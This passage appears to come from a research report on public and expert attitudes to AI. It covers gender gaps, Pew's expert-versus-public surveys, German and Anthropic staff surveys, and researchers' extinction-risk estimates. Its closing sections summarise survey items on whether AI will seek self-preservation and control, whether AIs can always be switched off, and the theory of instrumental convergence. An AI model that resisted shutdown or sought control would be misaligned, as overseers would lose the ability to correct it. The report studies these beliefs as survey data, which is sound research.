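Participants also described AI's benefits and risks in their own words. Women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits were, and 2 to 3 points more likely to be unsure whether there were any or to say there were none. This matches the American polls, where fewer women than men are optimistic about AI but the difference in pessimism is smaller. Perhaps many women have not heard a benefit they find convincing.

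### Do women have more to lose?

Women's jobs are probably more exposed to AI than men's, because women hold a large share of clerical and administrative jobs, which consist mostly of tasks that generative AI can do. Rogelberg (2025) reports a United Nations finding that women's jobs are nearly three times as likely as men's to face automation. According to the United Nations University, the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, estimated exposure task by task. Its researchers started with 29,753 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, asked 1,640 workers to judge a sample of them, and then had experts review some of the ratings. These estimates measure what AI could do, which may be quite different from how many people employers will dismiss.

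Borwein and colleagues measured exposure mainly by education, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily. They also used occupational field, as Hedrih (2026) notes in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*. Women held more exposed jobs than men, and people without degrees thought AI riskier than graduates did. Both findings fit the exposure explanation.

But women still rated AI as riskier than men with the same level of education did. Differences in occupation could explain this, since female graduates may be more likely to work in human resources and male graduates in engineering. Comparing men and women in the same occupation would test this. Among cautious people, men's ratings also depended somewhat more on their own exposure than women's did, which fits poorly with the idea that women are more worried because they are responding to the threat to their own jobs.

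Education is also a doubtful measure of exposure to generative AI, because generative AI can do much of the office work that graduates do. Education is related to income, confidence and familiarity with technology, any of which could make people less worried.

Evidence on specific worries is mixed. In the Quinnipiac poll, employed women were much more concerned than employed men about losing their own jobs, as the exposure explanation predicts. But the gender gap was just as wide on a health care question about harm to patients rather than workers. In Türkiye, Uğur and Dursun found no sign that women were more anxious than men about AI replacing jobs.

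Supporters of the exposure explanation could reply that women also have more to lose from AI in medicine, because biased systems may diagnose them less accurately. That may be true, but if exposure includes any harm that women might suffer, almost any gender gap could count as evidence for the explanation.

### Concern about social harm: the British study

Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, propose that women give more weight than men to AI's effects on society. They used the 2023 and 2024 waves of a British government survey of attitudes to data and AI, with 9,172 respondents. Respondents said whether AI posed risks to mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs, and the researchers averaged each person's four answers into a score from 0 to 1.

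The paper seeks to explain who uses generative AI, rather than who worries about it. In 2024, 20% of men and 15% of women used it for personal purposes at least once a week. The next table gives the same figures for people who named particular risks, and the shares of men and women who named each risk, calculated from the paper's appendix.

| Risk from AI | Women naming it | Men naming it | Weekly use among those women | Weekly use among those men |
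|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 40% | 36% | 12% | 19% |
| Loss of creativity | 34% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Disinformation | 28% | 29% | 12% | 16% |
| Data privacy | 23% | 26% | 12% | 21% |
| Mental health | 11% | 9% | 14% | 33% |
| Climate | 8% | 9% | 19% | 28% |

Women did not worry more overall, so the title is misleading. They were more likely than men to name job losses, mental health and loss of creativity, but slightly less likely to name privacy, disinformation and the climate. On the four-item risk score, the implied average is about 0.20 for both men and women. Cox's *Why Women Don't Trust AI* reports that women in the study were significantly more likely to worry about employment, privacy, misinformation, mental health and the environment, but this is wrong for at least privacy, misinformation and the environment.

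Men and women differed more clearly in optimism. About 44% of men and 35% of women were optimistic about AI's effect on society, though the appendix gives identical figures for optimism about its effect on oneself, so one set may be a copying error.

Stephany and Duszynski argue that the same worries put women off AI more than men. Their most striking evidence is the gender gap in use among people concerned about mental health, which is 19 points in the appendix (17 in the main text). But women with this concern used AI about as often as other women. The gap was wider almost entirely because men with the concern were much more likely than other men to use AI every week. Perhaps they had learned about the risk by using chatbots a lot. Both women and men who named the climate as a concern also used AI more than average.

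The figures for privacy fit the argument better. Women who named privacy as a concern used AI less than other women (12% against 15%), while men who named it used AI about as much as other men. Both women and men who worried about jobs used AI slightly less.

The researchers also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees to make a prediction, to identify weekly users from their risk scores, digital skills, education and occupation. Among people aged 18 to 35, the risk score was the second most useful predictor for women and the fifth for men. It ranked first for both sexes in middle age. Among people over 50, it ranked first for women and second for men. The models were not very accurate. Given one weekly user and one other person, they would pick out the user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings also don't show whether worried people use AI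 more or less.

Finally, the study matched people from the 2023 survey with similar people from 2024. Among women aged 18 to 35, AI use had risen in 34% of the pairs in which the 2024 respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, compared with 14% of the other pairs. The figures for young men were 38% and 22%. The difference was statistically significant only for women, but it was similar in size for both groups, at 20 points for women and 16 for men. Stephany and Duszynski warn against reading these results as cause and effect, since they did not follow the same people over time. Using a helpful chatbot could make people optimistic, rather than optimism leading them to use AI.

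None of these results separates concern for others from concern for oneself. The researchers designed their score to capture worries about society, but someone who names job losses or privacy may be thinking of their own job or data. Borwein and colleagues' main question has the same problem because it combined risks to "themselves and their communities".

Research on biased AI provides somewhat better evidence. *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations* found that women were more willing than men to question recommendations that showed racial bias, with average scores of 3.71 and 3.45. People who scored higher on uncertainty avoidance, a dislike of unclear and unpredictable situations, also questioned the recommendations more. But the gender difference remained after the analysis controlled for several cultural values, including this one, so dislike of uncertainty doesn't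 seem to be the whole explanation. Greater exposure to harm doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since racial bias doesn't harm women more than men. However, questioning a biased recommendation is very different from opposing AI.

### The white male effect

The fourth explanation concerns why some men worry so little, rather than why women worry more. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed 1,275 white and 217 non-white Americans. White women saw much more risk in environmental hazards than white men did, but non-white women and men had quite similar views. White men differed from everyone else, and most of the difference came from the roughly 30% of them who judged risks to be extremely low.

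If everyone rates a hazard at 5 out of 10 except for 30% of white men, who rate it at 2, white men will average 4.1. A poll would then show that white men are less worried than women on average, even though most of them gave the same rating as women. Similarly, the half-point gap that Borwein and colleagues found could arise if 30% of men scored about 1.6 points lower than everyone else.

Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, argued that such a specific pattern points to social and political causes, because a biological difference between the sexes should appear in every racial group. White men have generally had more control over hazardous technologies and gained more from them, which may make them more inclined to trust the people in charge. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* found a similar pattern in "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch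 of the Mississippi in Louisiana. Even there, a minority of white men saw little danger.

Kahan and colleagues (2007), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, proposed instead that people dismiss evidence of danger when it threatens an activity that gives their group its status. The fearless men would then be defending industries and pastimes that men like them value, and might still worry about other risks. Kahan and colleagues also cite research in which Taiwanese-American men rated health and technology risks about as low as white men did, so "white" may be too narrow a label.

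The available evidence mostly suggests that non-white men are no more wary of AI than white men, although the white male effect would predict that they are. *From tools to thieves* (2025), in which people described AI with metaphors, found that women trusted AI less than men did, as the effect would predict. But non-white participants, and Black participants in particular, trusted it more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it.

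In an earlier American survey of 2,000 people, analysed by the research organisation GovAI, men were more favourable to AI than otherwise similar women (a coefficient of 0.17), while being non-white made no detectable difference (-0.02). If a group of white men had produced the whole gender gap, and about two-thirds of the sample was white, the coefficient for being non-white should have been about -0.13. The survey had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect that large, since the standard error was 0.05. But the analysis also controlled for income, education and party, which may have absorbed part of any effect of social position.

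The political pattern doesn't fit AI well either. The least worried white men in the 1994 survey were more conservative than other people, but *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that conservatives saw more risk than liberals in AI medical diagnosis (β = 0.14) and driverless cars (β = 0.22). Men saw less risk than women in both. Jovančević and colleagues studied social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, which men defending a high position would be expected to have. In Serbia, it was associated with more positive attitudes to AI among women but mostly negative ones among men.

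Experiencing discrimination also seems to make little difference. In an international poll reported in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI*, 35% of people who had experienced discrimination expected AI mostly to harm people in their country over 20 years, compared with 32% of those who had not. Those who had experienced it were also slightly more likely to expect AI mostly to help (35% compared with 33%), so the main difference was that more of them had an opinion.

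These findings count against the racial part of the white male effect, at least for trust and general attitudes. They leave open whether a minority of unusually confident men produces the gender gap in attitudes to AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey, twice as many men as women expected AI to be good for society, which is consistent with such a minority. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that Americans think the people who design AI take better account of men's views than women's, which may be one reason for the confidence. But because enthusiasm is rare, the share of enthusiasts could also be twice as high among men if men in general were only slightly more positive than women. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to publish the full spread of men's answers instead of the average.

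### Designs that would separate the explanations

Some of these explanations may be causally linked. Magistro attributes the gender gap partly to women's exclusion from technical fields and to how parents and schools bring up boys and girls. Someone with lower pay and less secure work also has good reason to avoid risks, so exposure could produce caution. A survey analysis that controls for caution when estimating the effect of exposure would then understate how much social position matters.

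A better experiment would change one thing at a time. To test caution, researchers could describe either a company whose use of AI will certainly leave the number of jobs unchanged or one whose use of AI is equally likely to add or cut 100 jobs. The average outcome is the same, so only a dislike of uncertainty should make people prefer the first company. To separate exposure from concern for others, researchers could vary whether the jobs at risk are in the participant's own occupation or in one they would never enter.

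Such an experiment would need about 3,100 people, roughly the size of Borwein and colleagues' whole sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a gender gap of 0.2 standard deviations is present in one version of a story and absent in another. A survey of about 800 people has the same chance of detecting a gap of that size overall. Testing whether the pattern also differs by race would take many more than 3,100.

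Survey questions about extinction would help separate these explanations, because extinction would kill men and women alike. The exposure explanation therefore predicts no gender gap in worry about extinction, while explanations based on caution or concern for others predict that women will worry more. A pollster could start by publishing answers to an existing question on human survival separately for men and women.

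## How AI experts differ from the public

People who study or build AI for a living are far more positive about it than the public. In a 2024 comparison, 56% of American AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. This 39-point gap is about four times as wide as the gap between men and women on the same question. The experts' optimism is harder to explain, and on some questions they are no more positive than the public.

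### Whom Pew counted as an expert

The comparison comes from two Pew Research Center surveys, which are still the fullest evidence on how AI experts differ from the public. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its random panel in August 2024, and between August and October it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States.

To find experts, Pew's researchers compiled a list of 8,377 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS, a leading meeting for machine learning research, as well as a finance summit, trade shows, and meetings on ethics and government policy. So few people replied to the first invitations that the researchers waited for the academic year to begin and offered a $25 gift card. Twelve percent of the people on the list took part. They only had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research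 related in some way to AI.

Pew Research Center used "expert" broadly. According to its appendix, 40% of the experts were students, 66% worked at a university and 21% worked at a private company. About three-quarters were men and half were Asian.

Pew could not correct the expert sample for people who ignored the invitation, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply, the true share of optimists is lower than 56%. The public panel's response rate is lower, at 3% counting everyone who declined to join or dropped out, but Pew can weight the panel's answers to match the general population.

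### Large gaps on work and small ones on misinformation

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the country positively | 56% | 17% |
| AI will affect the country negatively | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
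| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will be good for elections | 11% | 9% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

Adults in the general public chose "not sure" more often than experts did, but this doesn't explain the gap. Among those who chose another answer, 60% of experts and 20% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

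The widest gaps in the table are on personal benefit, at 52 points, and on how people do their jobs, at 50. There was little or no gap on elections, misinformation and bias, so the experts were not more optimistic on every topic. They were sometimes more pessimistic than the public about particular occupations. For example, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of adults. For lawyers, the figures were 38% and 23%.

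The groups also largely agreed about regulation. When Pew Research Center asked whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, about 60% of adults and 56% of experts chose "not far enough". Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam for 80,000 Hours, calls the gap between the public and AI insiders "night and day", which fairly describes their general attitudes to AI but not their views on regulation.

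The question about "major harm to humans" is the closest these surveys came to asking about existential risk, but it is not very close, because a respondent might have been thinking of fatal crashes or automated weapons. Experts were less likely than the public to expect major harm, but one in five still thought it extremely or very likely within 20 years.

These answers are more than two years old, and public concern has hardly changed since then. Experts' views may have changed more, because they follow the technology closely and it has improved greatly.

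### Women who work on AI

Men and women disagree about AI more in the field than outside it.

| View | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the country positively | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
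| I would one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% | 18% | 9% |

In percentage points, the gender gap in expecting AI to be good for the country is nearly three times as wide among experts as among the public. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because so few of the public expect this that there is little room for a wide gap. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the gap is about 0.7 standard deviations among experts and 0.4 among the public, so it is less than twice as wide among experts.

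Female experts were still more positive than men in the general public on every question in the table. Expertise therefore predicted these attitudes better than gender did.

One possible reason for the wider gap is that men and women in AI do different work. If women are more common at conferences on ethics and fairness, and men at those on engineering, specialism would explain some of the gender gap. The experts' specific worries fit this idea. Female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information, but the two groups were about equally worried about job losses. Female experts were also more likely to say that AI designers take women's views into account poorly or not at all (64%, compared with 31% of male experts). Comparing men and women who attended the same conference would show how much specialism matters.

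### How much the make-up of the experts matters

Since men are more positive about AI and most of the experts were men, some of the gap between experts and the public must come from gender. The size of this contribution is easy to estimate. If half of the experts had been women, the share expecting a positive effect on the country would have been

0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 36% = 49.5%

instead of 56%. The gap with the public would then have been about 33 points instead of 39, so the male majority explains about 6 points.

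If the public instead had the experts' ratio of men to women, its figure would rise only from 17% to 20%, because gender makes less difference to the public's answers than to the experts'. Gender therefore explains between 3 and 6 points of the 39-point gap, depending on the method.

Race matters at least as much. Among the public, 31% of Asian adults expected a positive effect, compared with 15% of white adults, though Pew's figures for Asian adults represent only English speakers. If the public had the experts' racial mix, about 24% would expect a positive effect, which is 7 points higher than the actual figure. Matching the experts' age profile would add about 1 more point.

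Added together, the adjustments to the public's figure for gender, race and age narrow the gap by 11 points, to 28. The calculation leaves out education, and 86% of the experts had a postgraduate education. But education would need to have a far larger effect than it does in most polls to close the remaining gap.

### How experts and the German public weigh risk against benefit

A smaller study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compares how experts and the public weigh AI's risks against its benefits. In it, 119 academics rated scenarios about AI's next ten years, drawn from the same 71 used in the survey of 1,100 German adults. As in that survey, each person rated 15 scenarios.

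The researchers found the academics through their own contacts and by emailing recent authors and conference presenters, and asked them to pass the survey on. To count as an expert, a person needed at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field. These criteria were loose, and only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. Most lived in Germany, and 78% were men.

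| Average rating from -100 to +100 | Academic experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Usefulness | 15 | -5 |
| Overall value | -4 | -20 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. Their average rating for overall value was still slightly negative, partly because the list included many unpleasant scenarios.

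Brauner and colleagues describe the differences as generally small. On risk, the groups differed by less than half a step on the six-point scale, where one step equals 40 points. Their test statistics imply that the average expert perceived less risk than the average member of the public by about half a standard deviation. Pew's gap of 39 points corresponds to about 1.1 standard deviations.

The form of the questions may explain some of this difference. Pew asked what effect AI would have on the country, so people's answers depended partly on which developments they expected. In the German survey, people judged the value of each scenario assuming it had come true. Experts and the public ranked the scenarios similarly by value (r = 0.86) and somewhat less similarly by likelihood (r = 0.73). Much of their disagreement may therefore be about what AI will do rather than which outcomes would be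 good.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly risk and usefulness each counted towards a person's overall judgement of AI. They ran a regression for each group, with these results:

- **Experts:** overall value rose by 0.62 points for each extra point of usefulness and fell by 0.20 for each extra point of risk.
- **Public:** overall value rose by 0.70 points for each extra point of usefulness and fell by 0.36 for each extra point of risk.

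Perceived usefulness counted 3.2 times as much as perceived risk in the experts' opinions of AI, and 1.9 times as much in the public's. These ratios are calculated from the unrounded figures. If a new discovery made AI seem 10 points riskier, members of the public would need to see it as about 5 points more useful to keep the same opinion of it, while experts would need about 3.

The ratio for the experts is imprecise because there were few of them. It could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8, and the low end of that range matches the public's ratio. The evidence that risk counted for less among the experts is somewhat stronger, because the two risk coefficients differed by a statistically significant amount.

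Experts were less likely to treat risk and usefulness as opposites. The correlation between the two was -0.30 among experts and -0.64 among the public. This may be because experts relied less on the affect heuristic, the habit of judging both risk and benefit from one overall feeling.

### Experts find human extinction less likely

The German public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity within ten years. Both groups leaned towards "will not happen", but the public's average was -20 and the experts' was -76. The public leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI, with an average of +18, whereas the experts' average was -24.

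These ratings are not probabilities, and only about 25 experts rated each scenario. The public rated the value of AI destroying humanity at -43, while the experts rated it at -81. (The paper's text describes the public as more negative, but its table shows the reverse.) The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but some of it may come from how people filled in the questionnaire. Ordinary Germans presumably object to extinction at least as much as academics do, so it is more likely that some of them answered carelessly or avoided the ends of the scale, which would pull the public's averages towards zero.

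A pull towards zero could make the public's rating for extinction less extreme than it should be. But it can't turn a negative rating into a positive one, so it doesn't explain why the public expected humans to lose control of AI and the experts did not.

### Anthropic's staff in 2026

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and American adults what they expected from AI. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports surveys of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026.

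According to the summary, the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for its future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, as did 39% of adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff expect much more automation, but they don't seem to have a more optimistic view of how automation affects jobs.

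According to the Korean summary, the researchers attribute the gap to different experiences of AI. Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Someone who sees this every day might well expect more from AI than someone who uses a chatbot to write emails. But the staff also do different work from most people, so if AI speeds up programming more than nursing, they could be right about how it affects their own jobs but wrong about its effect on other jobs.

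Anthropic has a financial interest in the results. It published them on 16 October 2026 and, according to its *Announcements*, began its roadshow, a series of presentations to persuade investors to buy its shares, less than four weeks later. By late November it was a public company worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Investors will pay more for its shares if they believe that AI will soon make great discoveries. The staff may still be sincere, but the company chose the questions and decided what to publish, and employees may hesitate to sound doubtful in a survey run by their employer.

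The results are also weak evidence about attitudes. People can expect AI to become powerful without welcoming it, and a person who fears extinction might be especially likely to expect a Nobel-level discovery. Not all of the staff are experts in Pew's sense either, since the company also employs salespeople and other non-technical workers.

### Knowledge, liking, gain or values

Experts may be more positive than the public because they know more about AI, because they already liked it when they chose to work on it, because they gain from it, or because they hold different values. These explanations are compatible, and some evidence supports each of them.

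Experts' greater knowledge of AI could explain some of the differences Pew found between them and the public. Experts were much more likely to think that current AI would drive better than people (51% and 19%), and more doubtful that AI would learn to think for itself. But of the ten areas Pew asked about, the two groups differed most on work and the economy, where knowing how AI systems function is of limited help. Male and female experts also differed by 27 points on AI's effect on the country, although all of them knew enough to present or publish work at an AI conference.

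Education also doesn't explain why the experts worry less about job losses. In late 2025, Anthropic commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans through YouGov. Job losses were the most common fear, named by 64%, and The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that this fear increased with education. Pew's experts, however, were far more educated than the public but far less concerned about job losses. Something about working on AI seems to reduce the worry.

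AI experts may be more optimistic than the public simply because people who find AI exciting are more likely to study it. Among the German public, people who took readily to new technology saw less risk in AI, even without being experts. Pew's figures by age also fit this explanation. Among experts, 57% of those under 30 and 54% of those aged 45 and over expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. If years of learning about AI made people optimistic, the older experts should have been more positive. However, age is only a rough guide to experience, and a year or two of study might be enough to change someone's mind. Researchers could test this by surveying students before their first AI course and again a few years later.

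Experts were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally (about three-quarters, compared with a quarter of the public). Those at companies were somewhat more positive about AI's effect on the country than those at universities (63% and 55%). But self-interest doesn't fully explain experts' views. Among female experts, 64% expected to benefit personally but only 36% expected AI to be good for the country, so at least 28% expected to gain from AI without expecting it to benefit the country overall.

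The best evidence that experts and the public have different values comes from a survey about AI systems that can feel or perceive. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults in May 2024. The groups made similar forecasts. Both gave a median answer of 2050 for the year by which such a system was 50% likely to exist.

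The public and the researchers disagreed much more about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers. More of the public also supported immediate government regulation (66%, compared with 41% of the researchers). The two groups broadly agreed about when these systems might arrive, so different forecasts can't easily explain their disagreement over policy.

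Different values or beliefs about danger could explain the gap between AI researchers and the public. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers thought AI systems with feelings would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. The researchers also had more to lose from a ban, since it would restrict their own field.

Their caution about regulation also seems to conflict with Pew's finding that most experts worried there would be too little regulation. But the samples and the questions differed. Pew included people from policy and business conferences, and an expert could want more rules for AI in general without wanting rules now for machines that may not exist for decades.

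### A precedent in nanotechnology

Similar gaps existed before modern AI. In 2007, Siegrist and colleagues compared how 375 lay people and 46 experts saw nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. As Brauner and colleagues summarise the study, the experts saw less risk, and differences in knowledge did not fully explain why, because value judgements also mattered. Perceived benefits influenced people's overall opinion more than perceived risks did, as they do with AI.

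The experts' optimism may therefore have little to do with AI in particular. People who work on a new technology may generally think it safer than outsiders do.

Experts sometimes see more danger than the public does. Health experts tend to do so for smoking and obesity, according to research that Brauner and colleagues cite. One interpretation is that AI and nanotechnology experts are judging their own work, while health experts neither make cigarettes nor profit from them. That would support the idea that experts see less danger in a technology when they like it or gain from it.

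The other interpretation is that experts differ from the public because they know more. If the public worries too much about new and dreaded hazards and too little about familiar ones, well-informed people will be calmer about nanotechnology and more alarmed about smoking, even if they have no stake in either. To distinguish between the two interpretations, researchers would need to question people who understand AI well but don't build it or earn their living from it.

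## Does knowing more about AI calm people or alarm them?

Many AI researchers think that people fear AI because they misunderstand it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 671 researchers in 2023 how far concerns about AI's future risks were due to misunderstanding, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". If they are right, worry should fade as people learn more about AI. Some people who work on AI safety think instead that the sceptics know too little, because they can build AI systems but have never studied the arguments that such systems might escape human control.

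These positions are compatible if "knowing about AI" covers several things. A nurse may use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, and a skilled programmer may never have read about the risk of AI causing extinction. Daily use, general education, technical skill and familiarity with safety arguments need separate tests, and they don't all predict the same attitude.

### Daily use and general education

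In Anthropic's late-2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, people who used AI more tended to worry about it less (Anthropic, 2026). Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were at least somewhat worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. The share worried about becoming mentally dependent on AI was 46% among daily users at work and 62% among people who never used it at work.

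In the same survey, worry about job losses rose with education and was nearly 10 percentage points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not gone beyond high school. The heaviest users of AI are more likely to have been to college, so their education can't explain why they are calmer, and the gap between them and other people would probably be larger if their education were equal.

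The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about all 20 harms in the survey, including AI "going rogue". This doesn't mean that using AI calmed them down. Nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters or experimenters with new technology, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic itself says that their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. People who already liked technology may have started using AI sooner. To test whether using AI reduces worry, researchers would need to give AI tools to a random half of a group of non-users and compare the two halves some months later.

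The same heavy users were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in regulating AI, close to the national figure of 71%.

AI users who have more success with it can also be more worried about it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) analysed written interviews with users of its Claude chatbot. Users whom AI had slowed down, such as some artists and writers, were relatively likely to see it as a threat to their jobs. Among everyone else, the more AI had sped up their work, the greater the threat they perceived. Users in the quarter of occupations where Claude does the largest share of tasks mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the lowest quarter.

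This is consistent with the national survey. People who use AI may be more relaxed about it than people who avoid it, but someone who sees it finish a day's work in ten minutes has an obvious reason to wonder how their employer will respond. The interviews are only rough evidence. The participants were volunteers, nobody asked them directly about most of these topics, and Claude inferred their occupations, speedups and worries from what they mentioned.

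General education is no more consistently related to fear of extinction than to other attitudes to AI. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Harvard students are young and unusual in many ways besides their education, so this comparison is at best a reason not to assume that educated people, who fear more for their jobs, also fear extinction more.

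Knowledge of AI is harder to study in the general public because researchers usually ask people to rate their own knowledge. In the German survey of 71 scenarios, people who felt they understood AI saw slightly less risk in it. In the Clearer Thinking survey of Americans, however, self-rated knowledge had no noticeable link with concern. A self-rating measures confidence as well as knowledge, and confident people may be calmer about most things. Biały and colleagues argue that support for AI and resistance to it depend on ethical considerations, cultural meanings and people's relationships with institutions, as well as on what people know.

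### Technical experience and thinking about risk

AI researchers have plenty of technical knowledge, so we can learn more about the other kinds of knowledge from differences among them. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues analysed, went to people who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part.

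Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. These numbers are less reliable than they look. Of those asked about AI advances causing such a disaster in any way, 47% gave a chance of at least 10%. Of those asked only about disasters caused by a failure to control AI, 51% did, even though this narrower event can't be more likely. Random variation could explain the 4-point difference, but coherent answers should have produced a lower figure for the narrower question.

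Seniority had little effect on the probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes, but those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities. Only about 10% of the sample had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than humans, so most respondents in a survey of AI researchers know the technology well but have given its risks only moderate thought.

The researchers who had thought about the risks longest were more worried. This fits poorly with the view that worry comes from misunderstanding, which is how most of the same researchers explained other people's fears. But the survey can't show whether thinking about the risks made them worry or worry led them to think about the risks.

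### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked more closely at what researchers know about safety. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Experts needed at least a year's experience in machine learning or a published, peer-reviewed paper. Most of the people contacted had published at the NeurIPS conference. Others were doctoral students, professional contacts, and members of a Cambridge fellowship for AI safety research, which also funded the study.

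Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for seven of them. "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
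| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

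Field argues that the answers form two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think it will have no goals of its own, that it can always be switched off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to try to preserve itself and gain control, and think researchers should take catastrophe seriously.

The clusters are groups of beliefs rather than people. Field found them by looking for pairs of answers that correlated at 0.25 or more, and such correlations can appear even if most experts hold views between the extremes. Many evidently do, since 43% of all respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, which means at least 20% agreed with both.

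The column for safety researchers needs particular caution. Field puts them at 9% of the sample, or about ten people, but every average in the column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example), so only seven people can have produced them. Most came from the one fellowship, and people rarely apply for a fellowship in AI safety unless they already worry about AI. The gap between their views and academics' on whether the risks are overstated is too wide to put down to chance, but so small a group can't represent safety researchers as a whole.

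### What the sceptics had not read

Field also asked participants how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with the machine learning concepts than the other participants were, especially the harder ones. Technical skill and knowledge of safety arguments are therefore separate kinds of expertise, and a person can have a lot of one and little of the other.

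One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" it. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it. Still, most of the experts knew little or nothing about an idea that safety researchers consider basic.

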